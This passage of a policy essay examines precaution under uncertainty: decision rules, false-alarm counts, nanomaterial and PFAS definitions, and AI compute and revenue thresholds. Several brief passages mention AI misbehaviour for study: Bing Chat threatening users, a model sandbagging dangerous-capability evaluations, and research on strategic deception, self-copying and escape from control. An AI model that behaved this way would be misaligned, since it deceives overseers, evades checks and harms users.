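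The European Environment Agency is harsher in *More or less precaution?*, where it blames opposition to the precautionary principle on vested interests and on scientists who demand very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. The complaint about scientists is a little unfair. A false discovery misleads other researchers for years, so high standards of proof make sense in a journal. A regulator's mistakes have different consequences, and its standard of proof should reflect them.

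### A rule for deciding

The comparison can be made explicit. Let *C* be the cost of an interim measure, *p* the probability that the hazard is real, and *H* the harm that the measure would prevent before a test arrives if the hazard is real. On average, acting early is better if

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that a test is a year away, a one-year measure costs €30 million, and there is a 5% chance that the hazard is real. If a year's delay would cause €100 million of harm should the hazard be real, the expected harm is 0.05 × €100 million = €5 million. That is less than the cost of the measure, so waiting is better. If the delay would instead cause €1 billion of harm, the expected harm is €50 million, and the regulator should act even though there is a 95% chance that the measure will prove unnecessary.

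*H* is often much smaller than the total harm a hazard could do. There may be little reason for an interim measure against a chemical that would be disastrous over a century, if most of the damage would come later and a permanent rule could prevent it then. *H* also depends on how well the measure works. If the measure prevents only 60% of the 1,000, its expected benefit falls to 30 and the two options are equal.

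*C* includes what companies pay and any harm that the measure causes, such as illness among people who lose a useful product. The calculation therefore counts the harm behind Sunstein's objection, which is sometimes large.

The choice is less obvious when a test is several years away. Suppose the test will take five years, the measure costs 30 a year, and the harm from a real hazard doubles each year as the product spreads, from 100 in the first year to 1,600 in the fifth. Acting at once costs 150 over the five years and prevents expected harm of 155, so it is slightly better than never acting. Waiting three years and then acting for two is better still, because it costs 60 and prevents expected harm of 120. Rapid growth is therefore a reason to set a date for deciding again. It justifies acting immediately only if action will be harder later, for example because other industries will depend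 on the product by then.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The figures of 100 and 1,000 could describe two chemicals that differ only in persistence. One does 100 of damage in the year of its release and then breaks down. The other does 100 of damage every year for ten years, and nobody can remove it, so each year's release will cause a total harm of 1,000. Irreversibility raises *H*, which here reverses the decision even though the probability of the hazard is the same.

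*H* can rise much further if waiting takes away the regulator's power to act on the test result. A company can withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. In that case, *H* should include all the later harm that a restriction could otherwise have prevented once the test was ready. Diseases that develop slowly raise a similar problem. The European Commission points out that if the effects of exposure appear ten or twenty years later, officials can reduce them only at the time of exposure.

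Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after studies found harm in animals fed irradiated food, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983. If a "one-year" measure will last five years, its cost is 150. At a 5% chance of hazard, it has to prevent harm of more than 3,000 before the test arrives to justify that cost. Regulators who can credibly promise to lift a measure can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence than those who can't.

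### When the probability is unknown

For a hazard without a test, its probability, *p*, is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. Regulators can instead calculate the break-even probability, above which the measure is worth its cost, by dividing the cost of the measure by the harm it would prevent (*C* ÷ *H*). With a cost of 30, the break-even probability is 30% if the harm is 100 and 3% if it is 1,000. Experts who cannot agree on a figure for *p* may still agree that it is well above 3%.

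A rule that requires action once the probability of harm passes a threshold gives no answer when credible estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, as they may if they run from 0.1% to 20%. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) makes this objection to proposals for protecting AI systems once their probability of being sentient passes some level, because nobody can say with confidence whether a given system has passed it.

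*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, distinguishes two degrees of ignorance. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under "radical uncertainty", they cannot list all the events either. Radical uncertainty also affects *H*, because people cannot add up harms they have not thought of.

Decision theorists have rules that do not use probabilities, but these can favor acting too readily. Under one of them, minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Suppose acting costs 30 and prevents a harm of 1,000 if the product is hazardous. Acting against a harmless product wastes 30, while waiting on a hazardous one leads to a loss 970 greater than if the regulator had acted. The rule therefore favors acting, which seems sensible. If the harm is only 100, the losses from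 the two mistakes are 30 and 70, and the rule still favors acting. This would be true even if everyone agreed that the chance of hazard was one in a million, because the rule ignores probability. A regulator who followed it would restrict almost every product for which someone could describe a serious enough harm, however unlikely.

When the probability of harm is unknown, it is often better to spend money on learning more, and the rule shows roughly how much. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of a harm of 1,000, acting straight away costs 30 and prevents expected harm of 50, for a gain of 20. If a study could show immediately whether the hazard was real, the regulator would pay for the measure only when it was needed, for an expected gain of 0.05 × (1,000 − 30) = 48.5. The study is therefore worth up to 28.5, nearly the cost of the measure. If the harm is 100, the same study is worth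 only 0.05 × (100 − 30) = 3.5. Real studies are slower and less conclusive, so both figures are upper limits.

### Early warnings and false alarms

The rule cannot establish how often early warnings turn out to be right, and the European Environment Agency's histories are the best-known attempt to find out. The first volume, from 2001, covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, which drew its first clear warning in 1898, and the CFC gases that damage the ozone layer, for which the warning came in 1974. In every case, people gave warnings that nobody acted on in time. The histories show how much harm waiting can do, but not how often early warnings are right, because the editors included only warnings that proved correct. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they considered suitable.

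In a chapter of the second volume, published in 2013, Hansen and colleagues applied the same approach to nanotechnology, whose outcome was still unknown. As early as 1990, researchers had reported that titanium dioxide and aluminium oxide particles 20 to 30 nanometres across inflamed the lungs of rats far more than particles of 250 or 500 nanometres. In 2008 a team found that long carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, caused inflammation in mice like that caused by long asbestos fibres, while short ones did not. The evidence on nanosilver, which manufacturers add to clothing and kitchenware to kill bacteria, was less clear. Reviewers in 2009 thought there were too few good studies for a risk assessment, but that the signs of harm to aquatic life were strong enough to consider precaution.

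The number of consumer products in one nanotechnology inventory rose from 212 in March 2006 to 1,317 five years later. The chapter criticises regulators for moving too slowly, but calls their limited response unsurprising given how little scientists knew. The EU's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals did not solve the problem, because a company might have to submit a safety assessment for a nanomaterial when the standard tests might not give meaningful results.

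These findings show that the warnings were reasonable, but the chapter has little evidence on whether early restrictions would have been worth their cost, because nobody had good figures for exposure or for harm to people. Nanotubes are the most promising case for an interim measure. The mouse results pointed to long fibres in particular, so a regulator could have controlled workplace dust from those fibres without restricting the rest of the industry. That would have kept *C* low while toxicologists studied the other fibres.

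Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the same volume covers the false alarms missing from this record. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies where these existed, and otherwise against national reviews or journal articles.

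| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Endocrine disruptors |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were a 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin, the long American reluctance to allow food irradiation, the 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned with full force. The test that led to the saccharin label correctly showed that the sweetener causes bladder cancer in rats, but the mechanism appears to be irrelevant to humans.

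Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. Of the 88 alleged overreactions they counted, 28 were about real risks, which is a useful reply to anyone who recites a long list of supposed health scares. The count is much weaker evidence for the general conclusion. Four of the 88 cases, about 5%, met the definition of a false alarm, but this figure doesn't directly measure the share of precautionary measures that prove unnecessary. Estimating that share would require starting from a list of precautionary measures, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

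The definition also makes a false alarm hard to prove, because scientists rarely reach high confidence that something is harmless. At the time of the study, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be regulatory false alarms, the share would rise from 5% to 41%.

A bigger problem is that a "real risk" in this count may not have justified the rule that followed. The researchers asked whether the danger existed, while critics of regulation usually complain that a rule did more harm than good. The researchers counted DDT as a real risk, for example, but critics objected to regulating it because of malaria.

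Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also suggest that false alarms may be few because American and European agencies must meet so many legal requirements before acting. If they are right, the low count comes from regulators who seldom act early, and more precautionary regulators might raise more false alarms.

The 1976 swine flu campaign shows why counting false alarms is a poor way to judge decisions. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never returned, and officials stopped after about 40 million vaccinations because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease.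 By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the syndrome, six of them fatal.

The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States about $3.9 billion and 33,000 lives. A $135 million vaccine that fully prevented a similar pandemic would have been worthwhile if the chance of one was above 3.5%, and a vaccine that prevented half the harm would have been worthwhile if the chance was above 7%. The final bill, including lawsuits, was roughly $225 million, which raises those thresholds to about 6% and 12% (ignoring inflation). Experts at the time had reasonable grounds for putting the chance higher than that, so the decision to prepare was defensible even though the alarm was false.

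The decision to vaccinate immediately is harder to defend. One member of the advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Judging by the minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea. Supporters of immediate vaccination had a serious objection, which was that distribution might take too long. Still, stockpiling would have kept most of the protection against a slow-moving outbreak and avoided nearly all the vaccine injuries.

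### The same dispute over AI

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the probability of catastrophe because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

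Casado's argument concerns *H* in the decision rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns *p*. Casado is right about harm that people could do just as easily with a search engine, since a rule on AI does not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate *p*, but a regulator who does nothing for that reason is acting as if *p* were below the break-even level.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected these statements and replied to them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect particular kinds of risk because of how evidence is produced, though they do not oppose using evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what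 is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive statements than about subtle biases in its word choice.

A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Nine successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. Counting all 24 earlier shuttle flights lowers that limit only to about 12%, which is still high for a vehicle carrying people.

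Some critics of waiting compare current calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They point out that a 2024 article on evidence-based AI policy did not list company affiliations held by five of its 17 authors. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not settle whether the evidence on a particular risk is weak, because someone with an interest in waiting may still be right about the data.

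Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by forbidding certain uses. *Process regulation* governs how they work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including government research institutes, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

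The earlier calculation clearly supports low-cost evidence-gathering for severe hazards, but less clearly for mild ones. With a 5% chance of hazard and harm of 1,000, knowing the truth in advance was worth 28.5. A reporting duty that costs 1 is therefore worthwhile if it has at least about a 4% chance of revealing the truth in time. With harm of 100, the information is worth only 3.5, and the same duty needs a 29% chance.

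One of the two objections they consider is that the requirements on their list would burden developers. They reply that process rules are usually much lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That answers the objection for those three companies but not for a small firm, which might find an independent risk assessment expensive.

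The other objection is that process rules would make stricter regulation more likely. Supporters of these rules agree that stricter regulation might follow, but say this would be because the new information had persuaded legislators. They are surely right that a democracy should not avoid information for fear of acting on it. However, immature tests could produce alarming numbers that mean little, and legislators might act on those.

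Some of the scholars who had called for evidence-based policy have since moved in the same direction. In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan, published an article in *Science* on how governments should use evidence about AI. In the Stanford HAI interview *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained the article's main idea that policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that governments are not paralysed by the lack of it. He also acknowledged that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation in other fields, which was one of Casper and colleagues' main points.

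The article's proposals overlap heavily with the list of 15. Bommasani and co-authors want outsiders to test models before release, publish the results, and state clearly how much time and access they had. They want companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks. According to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute, they also recommend systems for reporting harm that occurs after release, and legal protection, modelled on cybersecurity law, for independent researchers. The article also proposes that governments help scientists reach a consensus, including on what they do not know. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that a major machine-learning conference should take a leading part in that work.

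Both groups think governments should act now to obtain evidence. They differ in emphasis on how far to compel companies. Casper and colleagues write mostly about requirements, while Bommasani spoke of incentives for outside testing. Their disagreement over substantive restrictions is harder to resolve. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. Under the decision rule, the evidence required should vary with the stakes. A costly restriction may need strong evidence if the harm is moderate and reversible, but much weaker evidence if it would be catastrophic and permanent.

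*If-then commitments* are an attempt to avoid this disagreement. Developers or governments agree in advance that specific protections must be in place if a model shows a particular dangerous capability. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, recommended them during the debate over SB 1047. It argued that companies would have little to do unless the capability appeared, and that sceptics and worriers could both accept the commitments without agreeing on whether it would. The article also warned that if legislators waited for the capability before starting work, passing a law might take another two years.

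An if-then commitment reduces the argument over when to act, but it depends heavily on evaluations to detect the capability. A dangerous model could pass them by performing below its real ability. Regulators can compensate by setting the trigger lower, though this would cause more false alarms. They can also require protections unless the developer provides good evidence that the capability is absent. For some capabilities, though, such evidence may be as hard to produce as proof that irradiated food was safe.

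*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the evidence is for one of the most disputed hazards, AI systems that escape human control. The researchers graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and the ability of a system to copy itself without help. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory, and they settled differences by majority vote.

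The researchers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations. The term is not an estimate of probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, while the two studies of self-copying reached opposite conclusions. No study was good enough to support a stronger verdict that any of the properties was present, though one did support a negative verdict on whether models understand their own situation. The evidence covers systems available up to mid-2025, and the researchers expect tests to keep lagging behind the most capable models.

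The most important finding for regulators is that even better research may not provide a fully realistic test for the most dangerous properties. Such a test may be impossible to run responsibly, because it would mean giving a model a real chance to escape. Toxicologists have the same difficulty with experiments on people, but they can learn from accidents and workplace exposures. An accident with an escaped AI system might be detected too late, or not at all.

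Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in evaluation and different expectations of evidence for different kinds of risk. That seems reasonable for a hazard whose tests will improve. If a conclusive test will never arrive, a regulator cannot justify a restriction as a temporary measure until one does. The regulator has to compare the continuing burden of the restriction with the continuing risk of going without it, and renew or drop it on evidence that may never improve much.

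## Deciding what the rules cover when the hazard cannot be measured

A regulator who acts before a test exists still has to tell companies which products the rule covers. "Dangerous nanomaterials" would be useless as a legal category, because neither manufacturers nor inspectors could tell whether a given powder belonged in it. Legislators therefore write the rule around a *proxy*, a measurable feature such as size, tonnage or training compute that stands in for the hazard. For endocrine disruptors, the EU at first relied partly on whether a pesticide already had certain classifications for cancer and reproductive harm.

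A rule based on a proxy covers some harmless products and misses some hazardous ones, but nobody can count these errors without a validated test for the hazard. Companies can also alter a product just enough to fall outside the rule.

### Particle size in the EU

In 2011 the European Commission recommended a single definition of "nanomaterial" for use across EU law. According to its *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), officials wanted a criterion that would give a yes-or-no answer. They avoided concepts such as "novel property", which would be hard to enforce and could change over time. They also deliberately left hazard out of the definition. It identifies materials that may need closer study, and a material that meets it may be safe.

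The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* defines a nanomaterial as a material in which at least 50% of the particles, counted by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one external dimension. Particles stuck together in clumps count individually. The definition covers particles that are manufactured, occur naturally or form by accident, as in welding fumes. The recommendation isn't binding, but legislators copied its core into EU rules on biocides, medical devices and general chemicals.

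Neither number marks a size at which danger begins. The recommendation acknowledges that no scientific evidence supports 100 nanometres as the upper limit. *25 years of research and regulation* (2025), a review of nanomaterial safety, notes that risks might also arise above that size, and that the pharmaceutical industry uses a limit of 1,000 nanometres.

The Commission's scientific advisers had suggested a threshold of 0.15% for the share of small particles, based on a statistical estimate of how particle sizes vary within a powder. The Commission thought this would cover too many materials and chose 50%, so that a material is named after the majority of its particles. That is a reasonable way to name materials but a poor guide to exposure, because a tonne of powder with 40% nanoscale particles falls outside the definition even though it may contain far more nanoparticles than a gram of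 powder that falls inside it.

### Counting particles or weighing them

If a powder contains equal numbers of solid spheres 50 and 1,000 nanometres across, all of the same material, half the particles are nanoscale. But a sphere's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so each small sphere weighs (50 ÷ 1,000)³, or 1/8,000, as much as a large one. The small spheres therefore make up 1/8,001 of the powder's mass, or about 0.0125%.

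The Commission's review compared its definition with others around the world. Applied to this powder, they give different answers:

| Definition | Minimum nanoscale share | Does the powder qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 50% by number | Yes, just |
| Australian working definition | 10% by number | Yes |
| Swiss guideline on safety data sheets | 1% by number | Yes |
| European trade unions' proposal | 80% by number | No, but it counts as part nanoform |
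| US reporting rule | 1% by mass, plus a novel property | No |
| Chemical industry associations | 10% by mass | No |

For the small spheres to make up 1% of its mass, the powder would need about 81 of them for every large one, and nearly 99% of its particles would then be nanoscale. The Commission rejected a mass criterion because a few coarse grains could exclude a material from the definition.

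Counting particles makes it harder to manipulate the result by adding coarse grains, but not by adding grains just over the nanoscale size limit. If a powder is 90% small spheres and 10% large ones by number, its maker could in principle add enough spheres 110 nanometres across to bring the nanoscale share below 50% without removing any of the original nanoparticles. This would increase the powder's weight by only about 1%.

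Counting is also difficult. Technicians usually need an electron microscope, irregular particles have no single diameter, and clumps hide the particles inside them. Cheaper methods infer size indirectly, for example from scattered light, and tend to give large particles too much weight. Two laboratories using different methods can therefore classify the same powder differently. Sampling adds further error. If 53% of the particles in a powder are nanoscale and a technician measures 500 of them perfectly, there is still about a 9% chance that the sample will show less than half. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point requires measuring roughly 9,600 particles.

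Better reference samples can reduce the disagreement between laboratories. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has released two for checking particle-size measurements, one of titanium dioxide and one of barium sulphate.

In 2022 the Commission revised the definition and added a shortcut that excludes any material whose particles have less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. Laboratories can estimate this figure by measuring how much gas sticks to the powder. A research project had tested many commercial materials and found that none below this level was a nanomaterial by count. But the shortcut can conflict with the count. The powder in the example has a surface area of about 6.01, so a measurement 1% too low would exclude it. If its large spheres were 1,100 nanometres across instead of 1,000, the figure would be about 5.5, and the powder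 would be excluded even though half its particles were nanoscale.

The revision also limited the definition to solid particles and replaced a list of named carbon materials with a general rule for very thin tubes and plates. It fixed the threshold at 50%. The 2011 version had let legislators lower it to as little as 1% where health or environmental concerns justified this, though no EU law had done so. Environmental and other non-governmental groups objected most strongly to the fixed threshold. The Commission replied that a varying threshold would make the same material "nano" under one law and ordinary under another, and that regulators could still act on materials outside the definition.

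ANSES, France's agency for food, environmental and occupational health, called the new definition too restrictive (2023). Its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) later assessed the likely effect on France's nanomaterial register. About 90% of 10,097 declarations would clearly remain, and only three would very probably disappear. Most of the uncertain ones concerned pigments in liquid mixtures. If pigments count as solids, an assumption ANSES considers fairly realistic, almost 98% of the declarations would remain.

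This loss is much smaller than the agency's earlier warning suggested. However, ANSES could not predict how companies would interpret the requirement that particles within a clump be "identifiable". A company might argue that the particles in fused silica clumps are not identifiable, and so remove a whole family of materials from the register. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, still used the 2011 definition in mid-2025.

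### Molecular identity in the United States

American law instead distinguished new chemicals from existing ones. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a chemical that is not on an official inventory. Companies can generally make a listed chemical without telling the agency. Whether the nanoscale form of a listed chemical counted as "new" therefore determined whether the EPA would learn about it before it went on sale.

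The Act defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity". EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) explains that molecular identity depends on the atoms in a substance and how they are bonded and arranged. Diamond and graphite are different substances, although both are pure carbon. Two crystal forms of titanium dioxide are also different substances. But a fine powder and a coarse powder of the same crystal form are one substance, even if they behave differently.

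As a result, nanoscale titanium dioxide, which had inflamed rats' lungs in early experiments, could go on sale for industrial uses without review as a new chemical, because titanium dioxide was already on the inventory. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited it in 2010 as an example of a nanomaterial that the EPA would not treat as new. Fullerenes, which are hollow carbon spheres, did count as new because their atoms are arranged differently from those of any listed form of carbon. The EPA has reviewed more than 160 notices for new nanoscale chemicals since 2005, according to its *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, and has often required protective equipment, limits on use or further tests.

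Nobody knows how many nanoscale forms of listed chemicals reached the market without such a review, because their makers had no duty to notify the agency. According to analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, J. Clarence Davies, a former EPA official, complained that the agency could not even identify which substances were nanomaterials. He wanted the agency to use its separate power over significant new uses of existing chemicals.

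The EPA's reading of the law was also open to challenge. The Environmental Defense Fund (2006), an advocacy group, pointed out that the Act lists "chemical identity" and "molecular structure" as separate items, which suggests that identity includes more than structure. In 2009 the agency said it would reconsider its policy, and it later planned a rule on new uses. By then, people the GAO interviewed were warning that many uses were no longer new.

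A 2017 rule required one-time reports on some nanoscale materials already in commerce. The rule covers only materials that combine small size with a unique and novel property. According to EPA guidance (2017), a company need not report particles under 100 nanometres that clump almost immediately into much larger ones. Under the EU definition, the individual particles in those clumps would count.

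Regulators can treat both forms as one substance and still examine the smaller one. REACH also registers them together, as the German Competent Authorities' *Nanomaterials and REACH* explains, but amendments that took effect in 2020 added specific requirements for nanoforms. The American gap arose because the main opportunity for review depended on whether a substance was new.

### Tonnage, structure and laboratory limits

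Under REACH, how much a company must find out about a chemical depends on how much of it the company makes or imports. Each manufacturer or importer must register a chemical from 1 tonne a year, and the data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For example, a 28-day toxicity study is normally required from 10 tonnes. Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure, and using it keeps the cost of testing in proportion to sales. But it does not measure toxicity, and ten companies that each make 0.9 tonnes of a chemical a year can put 9 tonnes on the market without registering it.

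Weight is an even worse guide for nanomaterials. A kilogram of 50-nanometre spheres contains as many particles as 8 tonnes of 1,000-nanometre spheres of the same material, and has as much surface area as 20 kilograms of them. The German authorities proposed that basic duties for nanoforms start at 100 kilograms a year, but REACH kept its 1-tonne threshold. The authorities also wanted to combine the quantities of all nanoforms of a substance, so that a company could not avoid tests by dividing its production among slightly different versions. In the United States, the GAO found that the EPA had not lowered a reporting threshold of 25,000 pounds to account for nanomaterials.

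Regulators have turned to chemical structure to define PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorine compounds often called "forever chemicals". With a few exceptions, the OECD's 2021 definition includes any substance with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom (–CF₃ or –CF₂–). A chemist can check this from the formula without an experiment. The definition is also hard to evade by substitution. When regulators restricted individual PFAS by name, manufacturers switched to close relatives.

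The chemical structure that defines PFAS is a better guide to persistence than to toxicity. Bonds between carbon and fluorine are so strong that many PFAS, or the products they break down into, last for a very long time. But the family includes gases, polymers and some medicines, with very different effects on health, and the OECD did not intend its definition to imply that they are all harmful. Which chemicals count as PFAS also depends on the definition chosen. Trifluoroacetic acid, a small and very persistent molecule, meets the OECD definition but not the narrower one that the EPA adopted for a 2023 reporting rule.

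The EU's 2023 restriction on microplastics was designed around what laboratories can detect. It covers solid plastic particles up to 5 millimetres across, and fibres up to 15 millimetres long, in products that contain at least 0.01% of them by weight. The definition has no lower size limit, but if available methods and company documents cannot establish the concentration, inspectors count only particles of at least 0.1 micrometres, or fibres at least 0.3 micrometres long. In practice, the smallest plastic particles may therefore go unregulated, even though they are the most able to enter cells. The advantage is that the exemption shrinks as methods improve, without any change to the law.

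### Training compute

For AI models, the usual proxy is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if this number exceeds 10^25. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

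operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold.

Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer knows it before anyone can test the model. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small developers. EU developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains.

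Improvements in training methods weaken the link between training compute and capability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a capability that took 10^25 operations in mid-2023, equal to the EU threshold, would have taken about 4 × 10^23 three years later. An early example is V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests.

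Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers a question, and using more of it can greatly improve the model's performance. It misses much of the benefit of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Specialised models may also be hazardous at a much smaller scale. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

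The EU threshold catches a growing number of models because developers keep buying more computing power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets a developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review noted.

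Raising the threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but the threshold already misses some efficient models and would then miss more. Which problem matters more depends on what the rule is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it makes sense for the threshold to rise as those models improve. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model appears. For that hazard, the threshold would have to fall as training became more efficient, until it covered so many models that it hardly worked as a filter.

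Regulators could instead measure capability directly, but the reliability and relevance of the evaluations remain in doubt. They can also use the two methods in sequence, with compute determining which developers must test their models and the test results determining which further duties apply. The AI Act partly combines the two, since the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users. A capable model trained with little compute can still go unnoticed if nobody is required to test it.

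### Company revenue

SB 53 adds revenue as a second proxy. Its heaviest duties, which mainly concern disclosure, apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and including affiliates makes it harder to avoid the duties by putting a model in a separate subsidiary.

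Revenue is a poor proxy for hazard. It mostly measures whether a company can afford to comply, though it is also loosely related to how many people use the company's products, which affects risk. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors may train a very capable model before it sells anything, and a company that gives its model away may earn little from it but can never recall it. The GAO saw a similar weakness in the exemption for small manufacturers under US chemicals law, because start-ups were doing much of the work on nanomaterials.

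Better training methods do not make a revenue threshold obsolete as they do a compute threshold, but they let companies with less money build equally capable models. An expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 concluded in June 2025 that compute was the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds but usually worked best with other measures. SB 53 imposes its full duties only on developers that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, which narrows its coverage. A rule that applied to developers exceeding *either* threshold would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would also cover many large companies with no advanced model. Annual spending on AI research might be a better second measure than revenue because it would include well-funded companies with few sales, but companies have more freedom in how they classify research costs.

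### Choosing a proxy

A good proxy is cheap to measure, hard to evade, correlated with the hazard and open to revision. Few proxies have all four qualities, and correlation is the hardest to establish without a validated test. Regulators can still look for mistakes by examining a random sample of products that fall just outside the rule. If an imperfect test finds no sign of harm in a sample of 60, up to about 5% of such products might still test positive. Two or three positives would be a good reason to move the boundary.

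The damage from a mistake also depends on what the rule requires. A low threshold does little damage if companies above it only have to send a short notice, but a threshold that triggers expensive tests or a ban needs a much closer link to harm. REACH's tonnage bands handle this reasonably well by adding duties in steps. A single threshold for everything, such as the American distinction between new and existing chemicals, gives companies more reason to stay on its favourable side and makes each misclassification more serious.

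Revision can be slow even when the law provides for it. The 2011 nanomaterial definition had a review date of December 2014, but the Commission did not adopt the new version until June 2022. The Commission can change the AI compute threshold without new legislation, yet in April 2026 it was still relying on a figure from 2023. California requires annual recommendations on its definitions from 2027, although legislators would have to enact any change. A law could avoid such delays by using a formula, such as setting the compute threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That would suit a rule aimed at the most advanced models, but it would move the threshold in the wrong direction for a hazard that stays the same as models improve.

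## Requiring companies to disclose what they make and know

A *disclosure duty* is a legal requirement for a company to report what it makes, knows or has tested. It is the least a rule can require, and it leaves the product on sale. Regulators can use it to learn where a material goes and who handles it before toxicologists agree on how to measure the danger. They can also use it to obtain unpublished test results that only the companies can supply.

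Governments that wanted this information about nanomaterials mostly began by asking for it politely.

### Two voluntary schemes

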